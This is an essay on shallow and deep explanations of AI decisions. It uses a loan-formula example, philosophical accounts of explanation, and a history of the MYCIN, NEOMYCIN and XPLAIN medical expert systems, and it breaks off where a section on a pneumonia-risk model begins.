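# Shallow and Deep Explanations of AI Decisions

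## What makes an explanation shallow or deep

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems work in ways that even their builders cannot follow. A neural network, for example, is a program that learns its task by adjusting numbers called weights. It may have billions of weights, and nobody wrote down the rule they carry out. Doctors, bank customers, regulators and engineers still want to know why such a system reached a decision, and researchers have offered them many kinds of explanation since the 1970s.

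A shallow explanation simplifies a decision while staying in the decision's own terms. It gives the inputs that counted most, the score, or the rules that fired. A deep explanation derives the decision from an underlying fact about the world that makes the rule sensible, or from a mechanism inside the model that computes the output. Shallow explanations are usually easier to produce and to read. It is less clear whether they can capture a model's underlying principles, meaning a compact generalization that accounts for many of its decisions, including ones nobody has seen yet. It is also unclear whether adding a deeper explanation makes up for what they lack.

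### A refused loan

Take an invented bank that decides on loans with a single formula, with all figures in thousands:

approve if income − 0.3 × debt ≥ 20

An applicant earns 40 and owes 80. The score is 40 − 24 = 16, and the model refuses.

The bank could give this applicant several true explanations. One is that the debt lowered the score by 24 points. This is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output (here measured against having no debt). Another is that the applicant would have passed with an income of 44, since 44 − 24 = 20. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this form for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. They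 define a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally, the two sets of values differ as little as possible.

Neither message gives the applicant the formula, which would let anyone work out the decision in every case. Each thousand of income adds one point and each thousand of debt subtracts 0.3, so paying off about 13.3 thousand of debt would raise the score as much as earning 4 thousand more. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, similarly distinguish explanations that list which inputs a system used from explanations that show how it used them. But the formula is still a shallow explanation, because it uses only the terms of the decision itself (income, debt and a threshold) and doesn't explain why debt is weighted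 at 0.3 or why the threshold is 20.

The justification does account for them. Repayments take 30% of a borrower's debt each year. The score is what the borrower has left after repayments, and the borrower needs at least 20 to live on.

Suppose that repayments fall to 20% of debt. The applicant pays 16 a year instead of 24, has 24 left, and can afford the loan. The model still rejects the application, because the 0.3 is fixed in its formula and the score is still 16. The attribution, the counterfactual and the formula are all still true of the model, but none of them shows that it is out of date. Only someone who knows what the 0.3 stood for can see that, and see that the rule should now be income − 0.2 × debt ≥ 20. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wrote that counterfactuals describe what a decision-maker believes, and that beliefs "need not reflect reality". Their example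 is someone who trusts people for being Capricorns.

### Trace, strategy and cause

The distinction is older than today's neural networks. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reviewed knowledge-based systems, which are programs that use an expert's knowledge written down by people, often as rules. It sorted the systems' explanations into three categories, using the example of a car maintenance program that has traced a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter.

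- A reasoning trace gives the steps. The user reported a spluttering engine, and one of the program's rules connects a coughing engine with the filter.
- A strategic explanation gives the plan behind the steps. There are three engine subsystems to check, and the program began with fuel because the symptoms pointed there.
- A deep explanation ties the result to a causal model of the domain. A clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor, and the engine fails.

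A driver who gets only the trace has to take the rule on trust. The strategic explanation gives more information about how the program went to work, but it doesn't give the reason for the rule either. Southwick attributed this to how knowledge is put into rules. The expert who supplies "if the engine coughs, suspect the filter" knows the reason, but only the condition and the conclusion reach the program. The link between them is "compiled out", and printing the rule cannot restore it. Southwick concluded that "shallow rules give shallow explanations" in the approach that began with MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s.

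A trace, which is a shallow explanation, consists of P and the rule that P leads to R. A deep explanation also gives the reason for the rule, which is that P leads to P′ and P′ leads to R. In the loan example, P is a heavy debt, R is the refusal, and P′, the step missing from the trace, is that the borrower has too little money left after repayments.

Southwick also proposed that an explanation has worked if the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. The applicant who knows about the 44 can act on the conclusion, but needs the justification to refute it when repayments fall.

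### Reasons for a rule and the workings of a model

In the systems that Southwick reviewed, people had supplied the knowledge, so a trace could show the steps a program took to reach its answer, but not the reasons for them. With trained networks, the steps also need explaining, because nobody wrote them. Researchers therefore look for depth both in the steps and in the reasons for them.

A justification uses knowledge of the domain to give a reason why a rule or pattern is right about the world. It shows why a decision is good without necessarily showing how the system reached it, as Miller (2017) points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal variables and steps by which a model computes its output, and a researcher can test it by changing them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take this idea in *Mechanistic Interpretability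 Needs Philosophy* from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organization produces some phenomenon. Knowing the mechanism helps people intervene, since they know which part to change and what should follow.

The mechanism of the one-line loan formula is known, because the rule and the computation are the same thing. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that has learned from its past decisions and has matched the formula on every applicant so far. The same justification still applies, because the repayments and the cost of living are as good a reason for the network's answers as they were for the formula's. But nobody knows how the network reaches those answers. It might work out the repayments and subtract them from income, or it might store something like a large table of income and debt bands with a verdict for each.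 Williams and colleagues stress that most tasks allow many algorithms, so success at the task does not show which one a model uses. To test whether the network calculates repayments, a researcher could look for an internal quantity that tracks 0.3 × debt, set it by hand to the value it would have for a debt of 20, and see whether the network now approves the applicant who owes 80. If it does, that is good evidence that the network uses repayments in its computation.

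A decision can also have a mechanism without a justification. Suppose the formula gives 5 extra points to anyone born under Capricorn, and our applicant was born in early January. The applicant now scores 21 and gets the loan. Every step is visible, and changing the birth date changes the outcome as the mechanistic explanation predicts. But nothing justifies the decision, because star signs have no bearing on whether people can repay.

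Which of the two matters more depends on who is asking. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) takes the side of the refused borrower and argues for justification. Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during a case. In Górski's view, a borrower has as little use for weights and formulas, and needs the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them. This is a persuasive account of what borrowers need, but it offers less to an auditor who suspects the Capricorn bonus, because a bank could write an impeccable letter about repayments even if its model based the decision on star signs.

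Such a letter would lack faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, regardless of how plausible it sounds. The risk is greatest with post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the decision. Sheh and Monteath contrast these with introspective explanations, which come from the same process that made the decision, and warn that users may not be able to tell which kind they have received.

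One common post hoc method is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one and is easier for people to read. For the refused applicant, the surrogate might be "refuse anyone who owes more than about 67", which is right for everybody who earns 40. But it would also refuse somebody who earns 60 and owes 100, whom the complex model scores at 30 and approves. Wachter and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how closely the surrogate imitates the model, how easy it is to read and how large a region it holds in. Outside that region a surrogate can be arbitrarily bad, and according to Sheh and Monteath, probing it is generally the only way to find out where it fails.

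An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly may still misdescribe how the model computes them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. The loan formula is behaviourally faithful both to a network that subtracts repayments and to one that looks up bands, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the network that subtracts.

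Researchers disagree about whether there is one correct account that an explanation should match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's internal structure fixes a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real mechanism, and a network may likewise be divided in several ways, some more useful for a given purpose than others. The dispute has limited bearing on how to judge a particular explanation, since both sides want causal accounts that experiments can support or refute.

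The word "deep" has other uses in this field. In an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, "deep explanation" meant modifying deep-learning systems so that they learn more explainable features or generate explanations themselves (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Sheh and Monteath reserve their greatest depth for explanations that include how a model arose from its training data and background knowledge. For the loan network, that would mean tracing the 0.3 to the bank's past decisions. This history is worth knowing when something goes wrong, but it doesn't justify anything by itself, because the bank's loan officers may have been mistaken all along.

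### Measuring depth by what-if questions

The loan formula and the lone counterfactual are both shallow, but the formula is clearly the better explanation, so depth must come in degrees as well as kinds. *Making Things Happen* (2003), by the philosopher James Woodward, offers a way to think about those degrees. For Woodward, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It needs the actual value of a cause and a generalization that relates changes in that cause to changes in an effect. The generalization must give the right result for the actual case and for at least one case in which an intervention on the cause produces a different effect.

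For a model b that turned the input x₁ into the output b(x₁), this amounts to a generalization G with two properties:

- G(x₁) equals b(x₁), within some chosen margin of error.
- There is another input x₂ for which G(x₂) equals b(x₂), within the same margin, while b(x₂) differs from b(x₁).

The loan formula qualifies, where x₁ is an income of 40 with a debt of 80, and x₂ is an income of 44 with the same debt. The counterfactual alone does not qualify, because it gives x₂ but leaves the reader to guess G. An applicant who hears that 44 would have passed may well conclude that the bank requires an income of 44. But a neighbour who earns 44 and owes 100 scores only 14, while another who earns 30 and owes 20 scores 24 and gets the loan. The counterfactual seems to explain the decision because it suggests a rule, but that rule is wrong. A counterfactual that suggests no rule explains almost nothing.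 For example, a baseball that broke a window would not have done so if the Earth had been massive enough to pull it down first, but someone who knows nothing about gravity would find this only a strange fact.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which does reduce the guesswork. Experimental support for rules over cases is mixed. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested rules and cases using a system that advised on insulin doses. Compared with no explanation, seeing two contrasting cases did not help people identify the factor that mattered or predict the system's advice. Seeing a rule helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision.

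If explaining means answering what-if questions, a deeper explanation answers more of them correctly. Philosophers who apply Woodward's account to AI judge depth by abstraction, scope and accuracy.

Abstraction concerns the variables. "Money left after repayments" is more abstract than a particular pair of income and debt because many pairs share one value. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 80 has 16 left, and so does one with 22 and 20. A variable can also be too abstract. "Something bad in the applicant's finances" would also include bankruptcy and gambling losses, which have nothing to do with this refusal. Scope is the range of cases that a generalization covers, and it may extend beyond one model. For example, the generalization that borrowers must keep enough to live on applies equally to lenders with different formulas. Accuracy is how often the generalization gets its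 cases right. "Large debts lead to refusal" has wide scope but poor accuracy, since an applicant who earns 100 and owes 200 is accepted with a score of 40.

All three are necessary. A list of the model's decisions for every possible pair of income and debt would be perfectly accurate and cover every applicant, but it would abstract from nothing and be useless for any other lender.

The justification is a worse guide to what the model will do than the formula, which predicts the decision correctly for every applicant. After repayments fall, a person who reasons from the justification alone will wrongly expect the model to approve the loan. The justification is better for answering questions about the borrower and about which rule the bank ought to use. People who compare the depth of two explanations need to first decide whether they want to know why the model gave its output or why that output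 is correct.

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to the listener's understanding rather than to the explanation, and grade both "knowing that" and "knowing how" from shallow to deep. One example is a short program that prints a song counting down from 99 bottles. A learner with a shallow grasp knows that certain lines repeat as long as the counter is above zero, and can make the song start at 77 instead. A learner with a deep grasp notices that the program will print "1 bottles", and can fix it. As in the loan example, deeper understanding lets someone find the fault. But not every listener wants depth, and they observe that a long explanation can be unnecessary or even annoying. A loan applicant who is about to get a pay rise of 5 needs to hear only about the 44.

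### Marr's levels

A third way to sort explanations comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for studying any system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate Marr, why that computation is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that solve the problem, and the implementation level covers the physical device that carries them out. The loan model computes what a borrower has left, for the reason already given. Its algorithm is to multiply, subtract and compare, and its implementation could be a chip or a clerk with a pencil. A justification belongs at the computational level, while mechanistic explanations of neural networks mostly address the algorithmic and implementation levels.

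Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to the systems behind chatbots. Their computational analysis starts from the main objective in training, which is to predict the next word or part of a word. A system trained this way should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

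That is a deep explanation by Woodward's measure, since one generalization predicts errors across many tasks, and finding it didn't require examining the model's internals. But it doesn't justify the model's answer. The training objective explains why the model is biased towards 30, while whether 30 is correct depends only on the letters in the list. Marr's computational level can include both explanation and justification, but the two can differ for a trained model because the problem it was trained to solve may not be the one its users want solved.

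The same three questions apply to every system that researchers have tried to explain, from the medical programs of the 1970s to the language models of 2026. The first is what people could learn from the shallow explanation alone. The second is what a justification or a mechanism added to it. The third is whether people given both could predict what the system would do next and recognize when it was wrong.

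## MYCIN and XPLAIN: medical programs that could show their rules

MYCIN was a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules that its developers worked out with physicians. When a doctor asked for an explanation, MYCIN printed the rules it was using, and many later expert systems copied this approach.

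### Working backward from a goal

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining. It began with a goal, such as identifying the organism causing an infection, and looked for rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal. Each condition in those rules then became a new goal. This continued until MYCIN needed information that only the doctor could supply, and it then asked for it.

The computer scientist William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a patient called J. Smith. One of the rules for identifying the organism, rule 543, has four conditions:

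- The infection is meningitis.
- The only evidence about the organism is circumstantial.
- The meningitis is bacterial.
- The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, the rule gives some support to the bacteria *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1). The numbers are certainty factors, which mostly measure the strength of the evidence. According to Clancey, they also reflect how important it is to consider each diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

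To check the fourth condition, MYCIN used rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. It then had to determine whether J. Smith was immunosuppressed. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (a person with weakened defences against infection) is not immunosuppressed. So MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether J. Smith was a compromised host.

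The doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and the program printed the rule that required the answer, rule 343. A second WHY produced rule 395 and a third produced rule 543, which took the doctor from a question about the patient's defences up to the search for the organism. HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion down to the rules and answers behind it. In Clancey's example, the doctor answers no and later asks how the program knew that J. Smith had not received steroids. The program cites rule 395 and the question the doctor had answered.

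These explanations were shallow but faithful, since the rules on the screen were the ones that produced the advice. A doctor could use them to find a wrong answer or a rule that looked doubtful. MYCIN is a good test of the limits of shallow explanation because its explanations' shortcomings were not caused by unfaithfulness.

### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was that doctors should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients younger than 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gives the age as 7 and recalls reading the rule soon after joining the project in 1975. Clancey knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

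For a six-year-old, a trace can show that the patient is 6, that 6 is less than 8, and that the program therefore excludes tetracycline. The reason for the rule has more steps:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore avoid the drug.

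MYCIN's rule contains only the beginning and the end of this chain. It forbids tetracycline even when the child has an infection that could be fatal and that the drug would cure. As Clancey points out, a doctor who knows about the teeth can see that the infection is the greater danger and deliberately break the rule. A doctor who knows the chain can also see that the age of 8 stands for a stage of growth, and would have reason to hesitate before giving the drug to an 8-year-old whose teeth were late to develop.

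Physicians who followed such rules often could not say why the rules were correct, or took a long time to give a tentative answer. Clancey attributes this to the steps in the middle being the same for every patient. Tetracycline always affects growing bones in this way, so a doctor can go straight from the child's age to the decision. Asking experts for their rules therefore may not reveal the reasons behind them.

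It is also unclear where a deeper explanation should stop. Someone could ask which molecules take part in the chelation, and the answer would soon lead into the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches an idea they already have. Most of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic are undesirable changes in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. A student who knows this pattern can understand a new rule about a different drug after hearing only what the drug does.

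### Teaching from the rules

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) noted that MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, so its rules looked like good material for teaching. Clancey built GUIDON to teach them to medical students. The students needed to know why the rules were right and how to approach a diagnosis, but GUIDON could explain neither. Clancey concluded that the people who wrote the rules had left out three kinds of knowledge, which the rule about corticosteroids illustrates.

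Support knowledge justifies the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

Structural knowledge consists of classifications that relate the rule's terms to other concepts. For example, taking steroids is one of several things that make a patient a compromised host, and the three bacteria in the conclusion all belong to a group called gram-negative rods. MYCIN had very little structural knowledge, and its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

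Strategic knowledge is the plan for deciding what to consider next. MYCIN's rules contained some of this knowledge, but in a form that its explanations could not make clear. For example, a rule about alcoholism has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Their order makes the program establish that the patient has meningitis before it considers which type. The age condition is there because the authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, and it keeps the program from needlessly asking the doctor whether a child is one. A trace prints all five conditions in the same way, so a student can't tell which are medical evidence and which only control the order of the questions.

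Some of the order of MYCIN's questions was arbitrary. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Any diagnostic plan that a student saw in that part of the questioning was unintended.

The missing knowledge also connected rules that looked unrelated. Another rule takes a white blood cell count below 2.5 as evidence for *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. Clancey expands it as follows:

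low white cell count → weakened immune system → compromised host → infection by organisms already in the body → gram-negative rods → the three bacteria

The steroid rule follows the same path from the second step on. One generalization, that patients with weakened defences fall ill from bacteria they already carry, therefore explains both rules. It also suggests what to expect from other conditions that weaken the immune system, even those nobody has written a rule for. This generalization is an underlying principle in the sense used here, and a doctor could read the traces of both rules without finding it.

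The same thing happened with a rule about protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The rule divides the protein level into five ranges and gives certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis in each. An expert summed it up for Clancey by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus and one above 100 suggests one of the other three. More generally, low protein points to an acute process and high protein to a severe or long-lasting one, because infection stimulates protein production. The rule is more precise than this principle but much harder to learn from, and a physician new to MYCIN would have had little idea how to correct it.

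Clancey also wrote a program to show how many rules one such principle could explain. Bacterial infections tend to follow the same sequence: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a part of this sequence. Its explanation of the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics may breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that alcoholism also lowers their resistance. It did not cover how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain, so readers had to know that already.

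### What NEOMYCIN restored

Clancey and colleagues then reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a strategy of 30 tasks and 74 metarules (rules for deciding what to do next), all stated without reference to medicine.

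The change shows in the answers to WHY. When a doctor asked MYCIN why it mattered whether a patient, Mary, lived in a crowded environment, it printed a rule that treated crowding as weak evidence (0.2) for one species of bacteria. When a doctor asked NEOMYCIN why it mattered whether Mary had recently been in hospital, it replied that it was rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history. A student could apply that plan to a patient with a quite different illness.

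But these answers still didn't explain the medicine. NEOMYCIN explained that its question about granulomas (small clusters of immune cells) was meant to help determine whether Mary had tuberculosis, since granulomas made this more likely, but it didn't explain why they did. In trials, Hasling and colleagues also found that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy.

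### XPLAIN and the digitalis adviser

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrated on justification. He worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. A helpful dose of digitalis is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others.

The existing program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, could translate its own code into English. In one of the examples in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981), if the calcium in the patient's blood was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons for reducing the dose. The translation was accurate, but it mixed medical decisions with record-keeping and didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. Swartout compared the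 program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which it could explain. Others asked for reasons. When one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmer had known this, but the code didn't need to include the reason to work.

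Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the adviser and record the reasons for what it wrote. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes how this program rebuilt major parts of the old adviser. The program needed two stores of knowledge.

The domain model contains facts about causes and effects in the body, but not about what a doctor should do. High calcium, low potassium and a higher level of digitalis can each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

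The domain principles cover what to do. Each has a goal and a method, and most of those that Swartout describes also have a rationale, which is a pattern to look for in the domain model. In simplified form, one principle reads:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which a higher level of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, maintain it.

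The program writer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It then finds the principle above and compares the rationale with the domain model. High calcium and low potassium both fit, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation through increased automaticity, as digitalis can. The program writer copies the method for each finding and replaces the general terms with specific ones, so that "reduce the dose if the patient has the finding" becomes "reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high". It keeps dividing the goals until only basic operations remain, such as multiplying two numbers.

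A patient may have both high calcium and low potassium, so the writer must also decide how to combine the two dose reductions. It checks in the domain model that neither condition causes the other, since otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. It then has the program multiply the dose by a fraction for each condition, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.

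The writer records each of these steps in a tree that Swartout calls the refinement structure. When the finished adviser asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN uses this record to put together an answer in three parts:

| Part of the answer, in paraphrase | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. | The refinement record, which links the question to a larger goal |
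| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. More digitalis also increases automaticity. | The domain model, in the parts that fitted the rationale |
| If potassium is low, the system will therefore reduce the dose. | The method, with the particular finding and drug filled in |

If the doctor next asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer, stating that the reasoning is the same as for potassium. It can also print the general principle and list the findings it covers. Suppose researchers discovered another condition that increased automaticity and had an additive effect with digitalis. A reader who knows the principle can predict that, once the developers added this fact to the domain model and ran the writer again, the new adviser would reduce the dose for that condition too. Swartout expected most of the principles about sensitivity to work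 for other drugs with a different domain model.

These justifications were also faithful, because the reason in the explanation was the reason the writer had used to produce the code.

XPLAIN could explain why high calcium called for a lower dose, but it had no medical reason to give for the size of the reduction. In one case, a patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose by 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20. The causal links in the domain model had no numbers attached, so the writer had to get any number it needed from the developer.

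### An error in the old program

The old adviser also multiplied the dose by 0.67 for patients with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, and its trace reported this correctly. While building the domain model, Swartout and colleagues noticed that myxedema didn't meet the conditions for combining it with the other sensitivities. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but doesn't make patients more sensitive to it. The adjustment belonged in the part of the program that calculated how fast the drug leaves the body.

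This is the best evidence in either project that depth can reveal an error that a trace does not show. Lowering the dose might well have been sensible for many of these patients, which would have made the mistake hard to notice from the results. But the developers found it while writing the theory, before any doctor had read an explanation. Swartout's paper shows the old and new explanations side by side but reports no experiment on whether the new ones helped doctors catch mistakes.

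### Do the rules need the theory?

In *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1982) questioned whether a diagnostic program needs deep knowledge, which many researchers expected to help expert systems with hard cases that simple rules could not handle. They argued that developers could take whatever diagnosis requires from the underlying theory and compile it into a structure of diagnostic knowledge. The program could then solve the problems within its scope without going back to the theory.

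Diagnosing without a causal model has advantages. McDowell (1991), in a study of diagnosis in chemical plants, noted that unrestricted reasoning from deep knowledge can take a lot of computation. Clancey observed that experienced doctors don't usually work through a causal model either, partly because they can't observe many of its steps. They often infer how a bacterium entered the body only after identifying it. A student who tried to derive every diagnosis from the mechanism of disease would be slow.

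The difficulty comes with cases the developers didn't foresee. Clancey describes an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley. Patients normally caught it by going to the valley, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area. Someone who knew how the fungus reaches people could work out what had happened, while someone who knew only that patients with this disease have travelled to the valley would have been misled. The developers could afterwards add a rule about the wind, just as they could add an exception to the tetracycline rule for fatal infections, but they would need the theory to know which rule to add.

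Chandrasekaran (1987) later described the limit in similar terms, arguing that a compiled program needs a deep model only when it lacks some of the knowledge that diagnosis requires. XPLAIN is compatible with this view, since the finished adviser ran on ordinary compiled steps and didn't reason about automaticity each time it calculated a dose. Swartout kept the theory so that people could ask for it and the writer could produce a new version of the adviser when the facts changed.

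### Explanations built separately

In the early 1990s, Wick and Thompson argued that an explanation need not follow the steps a program took to reach its answer. They treated explaining as a separate problem that needed its own knowledge. Their system, REX, took the program's conclusion and some of the evidence and built a new argument connecting them.

Human experts do something similar. A doctor may recognize an illness from a few signs and afterwards justify the diagnosis with a causal story. In one of Clancey's examples, a doctor reasons after making a diagnosis that since the patient has pneumonia, the bacteria must have reached the blood from the lungs. Such a story can be a useful check that everything fits, and it may be much clearer than the doctor's actual train of thought.

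The drawback is that the new argument can be sound even when the program's reason was not. Swartout had considered a related idea, a system that would analyse a finished program and work out the principles behind it. One objection was that different principles can lead to the same code. In the myxedema case, an instruction to multiply the dose by 0.67 fits equally well with increased sensitivity to the drug and with slower removal of it. A system that explained the old code from good medical knowledge might cite slower removal, which is true of the patient but was not why the program reduced the dose. The doctor would learn something correct about medicine, but the program's mistake would be harder to find.

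Swartout also pointed out that such a system would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN, so once developers had written that knowledge down, they might as well use it to write the program.

### Whether a justification shows that a rule is right

The project had treated justifications as objective evidence that a rule was correct. By 1993, ten years after the original article, Clancey preferred to call them design rationales, meaning records of why people had built a model in a certain way. People can give many reasons for or against the same rule as circumstances change, and a good rationale should include what was wrong with the previous version. In the 1970s Clancey had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". Clancey now thought it would have been better to label them as representations of what three particular doctors knew.

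Some plausible justifications are false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating it. Research has discredited this account, but the rule still works and the story still helps people remember it. XPLAIN offered no protection against such errors. If its developers had entered a false link between myxedema and automaticity, with an additive effect, the writer would have produced the wrong reduction and a fluent justification for it.

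A written rationale at least gives people something specific to check. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes a successor to XPLAIN that included an adviser for Lisp programmers. It recommended replacing one command, setq, with another, setf, to make programs easier to maintain. When a user kept asking why, it explained that setf can assign values to a wider range of variables, and that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. Paris acknowledges that some programmers may disagree, but the explanation shows them the assumption they would be disputing, which they would have had to guess from the recommendation alone.

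Clancey also suggested a way to test whether people understood MYCIN. Given another chance, Clancey would have handed the program to medical students, challenged them to find patients on whom it would fail, and asked them to explain the failures. This would have tested whether the students could predict its mistakes.

### What persuaded auditors

Researchers more often measured whether people accepted a system's advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system in a laboratory experiment. The system offered three types of explanation, based on a theory of how people argue: a trace of its reasoning, an account of its strategy and a justification. Ye and Johnson looked at how these explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions.

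Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification was the most effective type. This supports Swartout's view that professionals want reasons as well as steps. However, the study had 20 participants from one profession, so it provides limited support for general claims about users.

The experiment was also about acceptance, which is different from understanding. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A convincing but mistaken justification could also do the most damage in those fields. Southwick warned that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information needed to refute it.

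### Writing the theory down first

All of these deeper explanations depended on people having written the theory down. NEOMYCIN's developers spent many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what each part was for. Clancey worried that the method might turn medical experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge, and that they could need a lot of help with that job.

Swartout found that deciding how to represent the principles and the domain model was a major part of the work on XPLAIN, while getting the writer to use them was relatively easy. The new adviser could anticipate and assess toxicity, but it still lacked the parts that would determine whether the patient was improving, adjust the dose accordingly and calculate how fast the drug left the body. Swartout suspected that there was no easier way to produce explanations based on a real understanding of the program.

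The later Lisp adviser had the same requirement. Paris lists eleven example facts from its domain model, including definitions of simple and general variables and of what makes a change an improvement. A conventional expert system would have needed only the rule to replace setq with setf. Paris called capturing the whole rationale behind a system "a daunting task", and the project recorded only the parts that mattered most for explanation. Researchers who later added written knowledge to models that had learned from data had to make a similar effort.

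Even with more effort, programmers could not always give a deeper reason for a medical rule, because for some rules doctors knew only that two things tended to occur together. Digitalis suited XPLAIN because medical textbooks explained how calcium, potassium and the drug affect the heart. Most of MYCIN's causal rules, by contrast, concerned complications that Clancey found hard to express in terms of anatomy and physiology.

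## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

People wrote MYCIN's rules, so a doctor who doubted one could at least ask its author for the reason. By the 1990s, programs could also learn medical rules from hospital records, and those rules had no author to ask. One such program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records, but a hospital that acted on it might have sent home patients who badly needed treatment.

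### A rule learned from hospital records

The program was part of a project on cost-effective health care, in which researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, describe data on 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The records gave 46 features of each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did.

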